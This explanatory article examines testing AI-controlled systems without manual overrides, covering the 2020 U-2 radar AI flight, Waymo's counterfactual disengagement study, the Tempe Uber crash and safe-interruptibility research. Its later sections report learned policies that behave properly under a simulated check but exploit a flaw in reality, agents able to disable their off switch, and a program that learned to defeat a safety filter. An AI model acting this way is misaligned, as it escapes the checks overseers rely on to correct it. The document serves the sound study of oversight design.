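# Testing AI-controlled systems without a manual override: what is learned and what is risked

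## The 2020 U-2 flight and what a manual override does

On 15 December 2020 the US Air Force flew a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, on a training mission at Beale Air Force Base in California with an AI program controlling the radar. A human pilot flew the aircraft but could not reverse the program's choices about what the radar should look for. The pilot had no manual override for the radar, meaning a control that lets a person replace a system's decision while the system is operating. Many tests of AI-controlled machines include an override and a test operator, who watches the system and takes over if needed, such as the safety driver in an experimental self-driving car or the safety pilot in an experimental aircraft. What a test without an override can teach, and how much risk it carries, depends on which controls the designers withheld from the person and which they left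 in place.

### The flight

The program was called ARTUµ, pronounced like R2, the droid in the Star Wars films. The U-2 Federal Laboratory, a five-person unit at Beale, built it. Defense News (2021) reported that Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, set the task in mid-November 2020 and the team finished it in a month. Only one of the five, founder Maj. Ray Tierney, had flown the U-2. Three of the others were civilians with doctorates in machine learning, experimental astrophysics and applied mathematics.

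According to the U.S. Air Force's press release on the flight, *AI Copilot*, the pilot was a major with the call sign "Vudu" and the mission was reconnaissance during a simulated missile strike. The ARTUµ program took control of the radar only after take-off. It then searched the ground for enemy missile launchers while the pilot watched for hostile aircraft, both using the same radar. Breaking Defense reported that the mission lasted two and a half hours.

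The pilot and ARTUµ shared one radar, and the pilot could not reverse the program's decisions about how to divide it. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors* (2020) reproduces a long passage from Roper's Popular Mechanics article. "With no pilot override", he wrote, ARTUµ made the final calls between hunting missiles and protecting the aircraft. If the program kept the radar searching the ground when the pilot wanted to check the sky, the pilot could not redirect it.

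It is unclear how sharp this conflict was. The U-2's usual radar, ASARS, makes images of the ground, and The War Zone pointed out that the aircraft does not typically carry a radar for searching the air. The specialist blog Dragon Lady Today speculated in *Clouds, Codes and AI on "The Perfect Platform"* (2021) that engineers may have modified ASARS to look for aircraft between the pulses it sends at the ground. If so, the radar could run both searches almost at once, and the choice between them was less stark than Roper's wording implies.

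ARTUµ was an adaptation of MuZero, an algorithm from the London company DeepMind that reached superhuman play in chess, Go, shogi and many Atari video games without receiving the rules in advance. MuZero builds its own model of how a game responds to each move and plans ahead with that model. To reuse it, the laboratory turned the operation of the radar into a game. Kahn (2020), in *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*, gives the scoring: the program gained points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the enemy shot down the simulated U-2. (DeepMind, which had made the algorithm public, told Kahn that it had no part in the project.)

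The two terms of that score correspond to the two uses of the radar. A program trained in this way needs no written rule for when to stop searching for launchers and look for interceptors. It learns to balance the two according to how many points a target is worth relative to how many are deducted for a lost aircraft. People therefore decided how much risk to the aircraft was acceptable when they set the scoring on the ground, and the pilot could not revise that decision in the air.

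During the flight ARTUµ worked against a second algorithm. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an airpower research organisation, suspected that this was a proven program hunting for the same targets, which would give the Air Force a baseline for comparison. Roper's account suggests it was an opponent instead. At a press briefing three days after the flight (transcribed in the Defense Writers Group's *Dr Will Roper*, 2020), he described a fairly smart computerised system that tried to thwart the search for launchers. He said ARTUµ did very well against it and worked faster than people can. Neither he nor the press release gave scores, so the claim rests on the word of the program's chief sponsor. According to a U.S. Air Force photograph caption, the exercise was meant to prove both the technology and its ability to work with a human.

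Roper called ARTUµ the "mission commander", and the wing at Beale listed it as a pilot on the flight manifest. Vudu, the human pilot, described the program's role as "very narrow" and said, "For the most part I was still very much the pilot in command," in remarks that The War Zone quoted from the Washington Post. Both descriptions can be true, since a person can command an aircraft without controlling every instrument on it. Neither matches the headlines about a robot taking control of a spy plane, which Dragon Lady Today blamed partly on Roper's taste for publicity.

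### Where the accounts differ

Kahn dates the flight to 14 December, Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications* to 16 December, and the Air Force to 15 December. The Air Force date is preferable, and it agrees with Roper's article, which placed the flight on a Tuesday. The Air Force reports over half a million simulated training iterations, while Aviation Week, citing Roper, reports more than a million simulated missions over several weeks. Both figures may be right, since an iteration and a mission may not be the same unit.

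The disagreement over navigation matters more because it concerns how much of the flight the AI controlled. According to the Air Force release, ARTUµ was responsible for "sensor employment and tactical navigation" while the pilot flew the aircraft. Roper told reporters that it had complete control of the radar and navigation and no control of anything else, but the passage from his article mentions only the radar. Aviation Week also lists the radar but not navigation. Engadget made the strongest claim, writing that the AI "determined where the human pilot should fly".

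When a U-2 mission needs a change of course, staff at a ground station normally send new waypoints, and the pilot approves them before they enter the navigation system. Dragon Lady Today could not establish whether ARTUµ's waypoints needed the same approval. If they did, the pilot could veto the route, and only the radar lacked an override. The reading that fits most of the accounts is that ARTUµ worked out a route and the pilot, who kept the flight controls, flew it.

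On a normal mission, according to the same blog, the pilot hardly touches the ASARS radar. The ground station directs it over a data link, and the pilot steps in only to clear a fault code. This is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's statement that ARTUµ did tasks the pilot would otherwise do. If the blog is right, the program took over more of the ground team's work than Vudu's, and "no pilot override" described the radar's usual arrangement, since a cockpit override would have been new to the aircraft. It is unclear from the release and Roper's briefing whether anyone on the ground could still redirect the radar.

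### Roper's breaker box

Roper compared the arrangement to a household breaker box, in which each circuit has its own switch. The switches here were software containers. A container packages a program with what it needs to run and separates it from the rest of the computer, so the program can reach only what the operators have connected to it. In preparation, the laboratory had flown a U-2 on 22 September with Kubernetes, open-source software for managing containers. Air Combat Command's *U-2 Federal Lab achieves flight with Kubernetes* describes this as the first time anyone had done so on an operational major weapon system in the Department of Defense.

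For the December flight the operators gave ARTUµ full authority over the radar and switched off its access to other subsystems. Roper said that a container is either on or off, with "nothing in between". The restriction probably made ARTUµ less effective. The U-2 also carries passive receivers that pick up enemy emissions, and crews often use them to decide where to point the radar. ARTUµ could not control these receivers, and Aviation Week thought its performance may have suffered as a result. According to the magazine, the Air Force cared more at this stage about winning the pilot's trust than about performance.

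A breaker box limits what a system can do before it makes any decision, while an override is used after a decision and works only if a person notices the error in time. The breaker box works without anyone monitoring the system, but it doesn't prevent bad decisions within the permitted area. ARTUµ could have pointed the radar at the wrong thing for the whole mission with every switch set correctly.

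Roper argued that this design turns a safety risk into a mission risk, which aircrews already know how to judge. The argument holds for a training flight, where a wasted radar search spoils only the exercise. It is weaker in war, because a radar that keeps searching the ground while an interceptor approaches puts the pilot in danger, even if the AI never touches the flight controls. The U-2 is also protected by its electronic warfare system, which warns of threats and jams them and, according to Dragon Lady Today, has a longer range than ASARS. If ARTUµ really controlled only radar and navigation, it had no control over that system. Restricting an AI to one system makes a design safe only to the extent that this system cannot do serious harm by itself.

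Roper expected the switch settings to change. On a flight through a dense field of enemy radars, he said, a pilot might want to hand over the stick and rudder as well. *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot* (Hitchens, 2020) reports that he also expected pilots to develop an instinct for when the AI is performing badly and then to "pull the reins back". That design gives the pilot an override. Roper considered the AI of the day too fragile under adversary interference to be given complete control. The December flight thus restricted the pilot more than the arrangement he wanted for real missions, and the Air Force had not yet worked out how to certify ARTUµ for use outside a test.

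### Four meanings of "override"

People use the word "override" for at least four different things, and a machine can have some of them without the others.

The narrowest intervention is to reverse one decision while leaving the AI in charge. For example, the pilot switches the radar from searching the ground to searching the sky, and the program carries on from there. This is a manual override in the strict sense. Roper's article at least makes clear that the U-2 test had no such override for the division of the radar.

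Disengagement is the switch from AI control back to a person or to a simpler controller. A driver who takes the wheel of a self-driving car disengages the AI. On the U-2, control of the radar passed to ARTUµ after take-off, but it is not publicly known whether the pilot could take it back before landing. If the cockpit had a disengagement switch, Vudu could have taken the radar from ARTUµ, pointed it at the sky and returned it a minute later, indirectly reversing the program's decision. Otherwise, the program's authority over the radar was as complete as Roper made it sound.

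Shutdown stops a system without putting anything else in control. A train's emergency brake works this way, since a passenger can use it to stop the train but not to send it down another line. Shutdown is harmless only if the machine has a safe state, meaning a condition that it can reach and hold with acceptable risk, such as a stopped vehicle clear of traffic. An aircraft in the air has no safe state until it lands, so shutting down a program that flies one is dangerous unless something else takes the controls at once. Shutting down a program that only points a radar is less dangerous, because a U-2 can fly home without its radar. There is again no public information on whether the pilot could have shut ARTUµ down, but doing so would have ended the exercise without bringing down the aircraft.

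The last meaning is the fallback, which is whatever takes over when the AI fails or leaves its limits. It can be human (a person takes over) or engineered (a mechanism does). The most important fallback on the U-2 was human, because Vudu was already flying the aircraft and could bring it home without taking over from the AI. None of the accounts mentions a fallback for the radar, and the exercise could do without one because the enemies were only simulated.

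A driverless taxi can have a shutdown without a manual override if the company's remote staff have a button that stops the car but no way to steer it. The car then depends on an engineered fallback to find a place to stop, and perhaps on a human one to collect it. It would be misleading to say either that such a car "has an override" or that it "has none".

### Leaving an override out and being unable to have one

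An override was feasible on the U-2 because the pilot was aboard and using the same radar. The Air Force deliberately left it out "to provoke thought and learning," its spokesman said, but critics did not accept this explanation.

Other systems lack a manual override because of their circumstances. A radio signal takes minutes to reach a spacecraft near Mars, so nobody on Earth can correct a landing while it happens. Roper expected military space operations to need autonomy sooner than other fields because they take place at higher speeds and further away. Some decisions are also over before even a person sitting next to the machine can react. There may also be nobody aboard. Roper said that an AI could already fly the drones of Skyborg, an Air Force programme for aircraft cheap enough to lose, with no human pilot. A remote crew can override a drone only while the radio link works, and an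 enemy can jam that link.

The difference affects what one can reasonably ask of testers. If they omit an override by choice, they can fly the same scenario with the control in place and compare the results, and they should justify any extra risk. If no override could work in service, a test that relies on one may misrepresent the finished system, and the fallback deserves most of the scrutiny. Many tests fall in between, as when designers leave out an override that would work in the test because they are rehearsing for conditions in which it would not. The Air Force was more cautious with its later X-62A, a jet that AI programs flew with safety pilots aboard.

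### The design question in general form

Judging a test without a manual override requires knowing which function has no override and for how long, whom a bad decision could harm, and what the AI cannot reach. On the U-2, the function was dividing one radar between two searches, for part of a two-and-a-half-hour flight. A bad choice threatened nobody directly, because the missiles and interceptors were simulated. The AI had no access to the flight controls or the other sensors, though there is some doubt about navigation. In a driverless taxi, the AI steers and brakes on every trip, and a mistake can injure passengers or anyone else on the road. An AI agent that runs commands on a computer network may harm people who have no part in the test, and it can reach whatever its passwords and connections give it access to.

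Engineers have several ways to narrow these answers. They set operating limits, the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which a system is approved. They also set a test boundary, the physical, technical and procedural limits meant to keep an experiment's consequences inside the test. The boundary of the U-2 flight included the simulated enemy and the breaker box. Engineers may add a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the AI's actions during operation and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The breaker box as Roper described it was not a monitor, because it fixed which equipment ARTUµ could use without checking how ARTUµ used it. A developer seeking permission to proceed can present all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

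An override also limits what engineers can observe. When a test operator steps in, the engineers have to use a counterfactual simulation to estimate what the AI would have done without the intervention. The U-2's radar had no override, so they could observe the results of ARTUµ's choices in the exercise, good or bad.

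## What human intervention hides from a test, and what it teaches

People usually take over from a machine when it seems about to fail, so a test with an override often doesn't show what the AI would have done in the cases that matter most. If the operator brakes, for example, nobody finds out whether the AI would have braked too. This is the strongest argument for leaving out the override when the aim is to learn, and it may be what the Air Force had in mind when it said it gave the U-2 pilot no override of ARTUµ in order to provoke learning.

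### A formula for hidden failures

Let λ be the rate of harmful events that the AI would cause if nobody intervened, c the share of those events that the operator prevents, and μ the rate of harmful events that the operator adds, for example by grabbing the wheel and swerving into the next lane. The rate that engineers observe in the test is then

r = λ(1 − c) + μ

Suppose the AI alone would cause 10 harmful events per million miles, and the operator prevents 90% of them but causes another 0.5. The engineers observe 10 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.5 events per million miles. If they mistake this for the AI's rate and remove the operator, the rate will rise to 10, nearly seven times what they observed.

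The observed rate can't show this by itself, because one number can't determine three unknowns. If μ is 0.5, a rate of 1.5 also fits an AI that would cause 2 events and an operator who prevents half of them, or an AI that would cause 100 and an operator who prevents 99%. Solving for λ gives (r − μ)/(1 − c), which changes very quickly when c is close to 1, so a test with a better operator reveals less about the AI. For example, engineers who believe their operators prevent 90% of events, when the true share is 95%, will estimate λ at 10 when it is 20.

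The formula also shows how a test can rank two systems in the wrong order. If an AI would cause 4 events per million miles on its own, and its operator prevents 60% of them but adds 0.5, the observed rate is 2.1. This AI looks worse than the one in the first example, although it would cause less than half as much harm without an operator.

Removing the operator reduces harm only if μ is larger than λc, the rate of events that the operator prevents. In the first example the operator prevents 9 and adds 0.5, so the test is much safer with the operator. If engineers improved the AI until λ was 0.5, the same operator would prevent 0.45 and add 0.5, making the test slightly less safe. In practice μ would probably fall as well, since people have less reason to take the controls of a machine that rarely goes wrong.

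The formula makes an important simplification by treating c as a single number. Operators can prevent some kinds of accident much more easily than others, so their interventions change the mix of events that engineers see as well as the total.

### Waymo's 2020 study

The driverless-taxi company Waymo tried to estimate what human intervention had hidden in tests of its own fleet. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers its cars in part of the Phoenix area, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. In 2019 the cars drove 6.1 million miles with a trained operator behind the wheel. Between January 2019 and September 2020 they drove another 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. The study counted every contact with another object, however light, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Waymo also simulated what would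 have happened after each disengagement if the operator had left the AI in control.

This produced 47 contacts, which Waymo listed as 18 actual and 29 simulated. One of the actual contacts happened in driverless operation, which leaves an estimated 46 with an operator aboard. Of these, 19 happened, including two that Waymo listed as simulated because the simulation gave a worse outcome than the real one. The operators avoided the other 27. If they caused none themselves, c was about 0.59, and the AI alone would have had about 7.5 contacts per million miles, compared with the fleet's 3.1.

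The kinds of contact differ even more than the totals.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. An operator can do little to prevent that, but can brake for a car that pulls out of a side road. In the simulations, the main problem was at junctions and lane changes, but someone who saw only the actual collisions would conclude that it was other people's tailgating. In four simulations, the Waymo slowed to turn right, another driver tried to pass it on the right, and the Waymo turned into that driver's path. The operator had disengaged in time in each case, so the fleet's actual record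 contained no collision of this kind.

Operators' interventions also kept most of the worst events out of the record of actual collisions. Eight of the 47 events were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. One of these happened in driverless operation. Of the other seven, five were simulated, so the record of driving with an operator shows only two. The most severe was a simulated collision with a car turning left across the Waymo's path. Nearly all the events, including these eight, involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else, which affects who is to blame but not whether a passenger in a driverless car is in a collision.

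Interventions also hide the AI's successes. The simulation showed no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. Most of these were probably routine, since Waymo counted every switch out of automated driving, but some must have been moments when the operator was worried and the AI would have coped. Engineers therefore learn little from a test with an override about how well the AI recovers from trouble.

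The 65,000 driverless miles were too few to check any of this. A rate of 7.5 contacts per million miles would produce about half a contact over that distance. There was one contact, when a driver hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing down.

### How a counterfactual simulation works

Waymo's simulation begins at the moment of disengagement. Engineers load the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, together with its sensor recordings, and run the driving software from that point for a few seconds. For the 2020 study they used the version that was on the car at the time. Later versions had benefited from these disengagements, so using them would have made the AI look better than it was.

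The engineers then check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If it doesn't, they count no contact. An overlap doesn't necessarily mean there would have been a collision, because the other road users were reacting to what the operator did. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, disengages the AI and resumes speed. In the simulation the AI keeps slowing, and the recorded vehicle behind, which had no reason to brake in reality, drives through the simulated car.

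In such cases Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded path with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. The model includes a response time and physical limits on braking and steering, and Waymo calibrated it on real collisions and near-collisions. If the simulated car and the other road user still collide, the engineers estimate the likely injuries from the type of object, the speed and the angle of impact.

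This is a reasonable method, but its results depend on how the engineers model other people. The 2020 study gave each road user a single predicted response, whereas real drivers differ and are sometimes looking at their phones. Some of the 29 simulated contacts might never have happened on the road, and some of the events that were harmless in simulation might have ended in a crash. The simulation could also miss a driver swerving because the AI's manoeuvre startled them, since it uses the behaviour model only when the paths overlap.

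The simulated head-on collision shows how much a result can depend on one assumption. A driver was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have reacted. That is plausible, but a more alert driver might have avoided the collision. Outsiders can't easily test such assumptions because the behaviour models are proprietary.

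A real drive shows only the outcome of the action taken, so no one can check a prediction about a different action against what would really have happened. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, got round this with CARLA, a driving simulator that can rerun the same scene with a different action. They built 186 cases in which another vehicle pulled out of a side street, cut in or braked, and had two AI video models predict what the test car's camera would have recorded if the car had sped up, slowed or stopped.

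The models received the start of the scene and the new action, and their predictions mostly left out the event that had occurred. On one of two similar measures, where 0 means the event is missing from the prediction and 1 means the prediction matches the rerun, they scored 0.38 and 0.31. They predicted a plausible future for that kind of scene instead of working out what would have changed in this one. When the researchers also supplied evidence from the rest of the original recording, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

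Waymo's 2020 method avoids this mistake because it keeps the recorded movements of other road users unless there is a reason to change them. The CARLA experiment is not evidence that the rest of the method works, because it covered only about a second after the change of action and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts. Predicting how other road users would have reacted is the harder part of Waymo's problem.

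### What driverless miles have added

Without an operator, c and μ are both zero and the observed rate is λ. Waymo has now driven far enough without operators to measure λ. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, which Kusano and colleagues published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 92%, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were each down 82%. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

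The same group's earlier paper, on 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. With the longer record, the researchers could divide the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that must report to the US road-safety regulator. That method can't measure how often cars crash, but its results are consistent with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

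Waymo has since extended the count using the same methods, although the newer figures have not been peer reviewed. Its *Safety Impact* page lists 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the rate is 0.01 against a benchmark of 0.21. The 2020 study could not have made this last comparison because it recorded no severe crashes on the road or in simulation, and Schwall and colleagues warned that 6.1 million miles was too little to draw conclusions about them.

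The largest group of hidden contacts in the 2020 simulations occurred at intersections, but intersections now account for few of the injuries. Waymo lists 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404. Front-to-rear crashes are the largest group, with 88 against a predicted 169. These figures do not show that the simulations exaggerated the danger at intersections, because the software, the vehicles and the cities have changed since 2019, and the earlier study counted light contacts as well as injuries. To check the simulations properly, Waymo would have to run the same software on the same roads with and without operators.

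The comparison with human drivers also has weaknesses. Waymo must report even minor crashes, while people leave many unreported, so the benchmark for injury crashes includes an estimated correction. Underreporting may vary from city to city, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. Insurance claims provide a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with newer cars that have modern driver-assistance systems. Errors in the benchmark are unlikely to account for reductions this large.

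This record comes from a system that Waymo considered ready to drive alone, so it doesn't show that removing the operators earlier would have been safe, or that another company could do the same. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that automated cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as human drivers. Without safety drivers, cars from Waymo's rival Cruise crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though both samples were small (about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise). The overall rate for supervised cars didn't reveal that difference.

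### How interruptions can distort learning

If the AI is still learning during the test, interventions can also change the behaviour it learns. This risk arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for fetching boxes from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside to protect it, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for fetching to 0.5, ignoring the time the robot needs to get outside, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

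Whether this happens depends on a detail of the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning: R + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: R + γ Q(s′, a′)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the highest value among all the actions available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action that actually came next.

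Suppose a self-driving car is close to the kerb. Its best next action is worth 10, but the operator makes an emergency stop worth 2. Q-learning uses 10 in its update target, as if the operator had not intervened, while Sarsa uses 2. After many such interruptions, Sarsa will assign a low value to approaching the kerb, even if the AI's own plan was fine.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the point with a task that has only two situations. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the best plan earns 1 per step, for a total value of 2, and a timid plan earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. The best plan passes through a situation in which a person interrupts at least half the time, which reduces its value to 1.75 or less. Sarsa therefore settles on the timid plan, while Q-learning still finds the best one. A small change fixes Sarsa. When it updates its estimates, it should use an action drawn from its own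 policy instead of the action that the interruption imposed. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the data is likely to introduce a bias too.

The proof for Q-learning requires the program to keep trying every action in every situation, which is awkward for real tests. If a person always steps in at the same point, the program can't learn what happens after that point. Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by letting an interruption take effect only with a certain probability, which rises towards 1 as learning continues. A safety driver can't skip interventions in this way, because nobody would let a car occasionally run off the road to train it. The algorithm and the engineers therefore both lack data on what would have happened without the intervention.

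In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) put the problem into a small artificial world where a program can disable its own off switch. They explained that Q-learning ignores overrides and Sarsa does not because Sarsa learns "on-policy", meaning that it estimates the value of the behaviour it is carrying out, whereas Q-learning can estimate the value of a different behaviour. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed that this is not the deciding factor, since one on-policy version of Sarsa also ignores overrides. It does so because, like Q-learning, it leaves the operator's replacement action out of its estimates.

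Langlois and Everitt also ran an experiment in which a program could earn extra reward by exploiting a flaw in its task. Before letting the program act for real, a supervisor ran its policy in simulation and cancelled the real action if the policy exploited the flaw there. Q-learning produced a policy that exploited the flaw in both simulation and reality, so the supervisor stopped it every time. An evolutionary method, which keeps whichever policies score best, produced a policy that behaved properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, so it passed the check and earned more reward. Langlois and Everitt write that Q-learning is arguably preferable here because its failures make the faulty reward obvious.

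An override therefore need not distort learning if the designers choose an algorithm that ignores it, but that choice can cause problems elsewhere. In another of the artificial worlds, a bottle of whisky on the program's path makes its later moves partly random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because their calculations left out the damage to their own control just as they left out the operator.

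### Corrections as training data

The main reply to the case against overrides is that interventions also provide data. A test without an override can show that the AI failed, but not what a competent person would have done instead. Schwall and colleagues report that when a simulation of a disengagement reveals something to improve, Waymo uses it to develop and test software changes. It also adds the events to a library of scenarios for testing future versions. Waymo can then apply what it learns from one car to the whole fleet.

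Some methods use the corrections directly. In imitation learning, an AI learns to copy what a person does in each situation. Recordings of ordinary human driving are a weak source of examples, because good drivers rarely get into the positions that an AI's mistakes lead to. If the AI drives and a person takes over when necessary, each takeover supplies an example from one of those positions, so the AI can learn to get back to the middle of the lane as well as stay there.

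Corrections are much more useful for improving a system than for measuring it. A takeover shows that a person preferred another action, but not that the AI's action would have caused harm. If operators are nervous, the program may learn to be overly cautious. If they miss a danger, a program that treats the lack of a correction as approval will learn that the danger was acceptable. Training a separate filter to block bad actions also carries a risk. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2018) in which the program learned to produce inputs that defeated such a filter.

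Engineers can use an intervention to improve the next version of a system or to test it, but the test is no longer fair once the software has learned from that event, because a good result then shows little about how it would handle new ones. This was Waymo's reason for replaying the 2019 disengagements with 2019 software.

### Ways to test with the override in place

The most cautious alternative is to run the AI without giving it control. A person drives, the AI receives the same sensor data, and engineers compare its decisions with the person's. This method, which developers often call shadow mode, is good at finding objects that the AI failed to detect and places where it would have chosen differently, and the AI can't hurt anyone. But the AI's choices don't affect the sensor data it receives next. If it would have steered further left, the next camera image still comes from where the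 person drove, so small errors can't build up over several seconds as they would if the AI were driving. Zhang and colleagues' point about real driving also applies here, since the recording contains only the result of the person's action.

Replaying interventions in simulation lets the AI's choices move the simulated car, so it is the only one of these methods that estimates whether a particular intervention prevented harm. It can't show how other people would really have behaved, which is a serious limit because collisions often begin with someone doing something unusual. It also covers only a few seconds. If an operator takes over before a complicated junction and drives through it, the replay may end before the difficult part begins.

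Counting every intervention as a failure needs no model of other people, but it gives the AI no credit for situations it would have handled. In Waymo's case, this would be far too strict. If 27 avoided contacts make up less than 0.1% of disengagements, the study had more than 27,000 disengagements. Counting all of them would give over 4,400 failures per million miles, compared with an estimated 7.5 contacts. Counting only safety-related disengagements would be more sensible, but someone would have to decide which ones qualify. The count also depends on how cautious the operators are, so it can't rank two companies fairly. A company could improve its score by telling operators to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the test more dangerous.

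For the Waymo fleet, the contacts that actually happened give a low figure of about 3 per million miles, and the disengagement count gives a high one in the thousands. Only the simulation narrows that range, and nobody can check its assumptions against what would have happened without the operators. Removing the operators would have replaced the simulation's estimate with a count. If the estimate was right, removing them would also have caused 27 more contacts on public roads in Arizona, most of them minor and about five hard enough to set off an airbag.

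## How reliably people take over

The safety that a test operator adds depends mainly on the share of harmful events the operator prevents, which is c in the formula for hidden failures. Even for a trained operator, this share varies with how much time there is to respond to the machine's mistakes, and it may fall as the machine gets better.

### The steps of a takeover

A person who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide to intervene and then act. After that the machine needs time to respond, as a car does when it brakes. If T is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm itself, the takeover works only if

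t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(respond) < T

All the steps must fit within T, so a delay in one leaves less time for the others. Suppose T is four seconds and the car needs two of them to stop. An operator who spends the first two seconds looking elsewhere can't prevent the accident, however good their reflexes are.

A timely intervention can also be wrong. In 1979 a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the operators, facing many alarms at once, wrongly concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. They had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. More than a third of the reactor core melted. The operators'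 override made the accident worse, and in the formula this harm counts towards μ.

Checks on a driver's attention can themselves cause problems. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, drivers described accidentally switching off their cars' automation while moving the steering wheel to prove that their hands were on it. Some systems also disengage when their sensors detect that the driver is inattentive, which returns control to someone who isn't ready for it.

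### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and the video of the operator. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

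| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that isn't moving | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes | Looking down |
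| 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she steers | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the woman early enough to respond but couldn't predict her path. Uber hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, which it needed to predict where she was going.

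Uber had also built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take control, but no alarm alerted her when it began. The SUV travelled about 60 feet in that second. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

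An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The SUV came out of a curve 243 feet and 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking begun within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. That limit seems cautious, because it appears to subtract the SUV's stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the time to impact, and a car covers less distance while braking than at constant speed. At 44 mph, with the deceleration that the police measured for that road, the SUV needed about 70 feet to stop, which would have left the operator about 2.7 seconds to start braking. When the operator looked up with one second left, even an instant reaction could only have reduced the speed of the impact.

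The Uber operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. On the previous lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same road, with no consequences. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since she had completed three weeks of training and 73 automated trips round the route, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

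Uber had removed other protections while relying on the operator. Until about five months before the crash, each car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record problems. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

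Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

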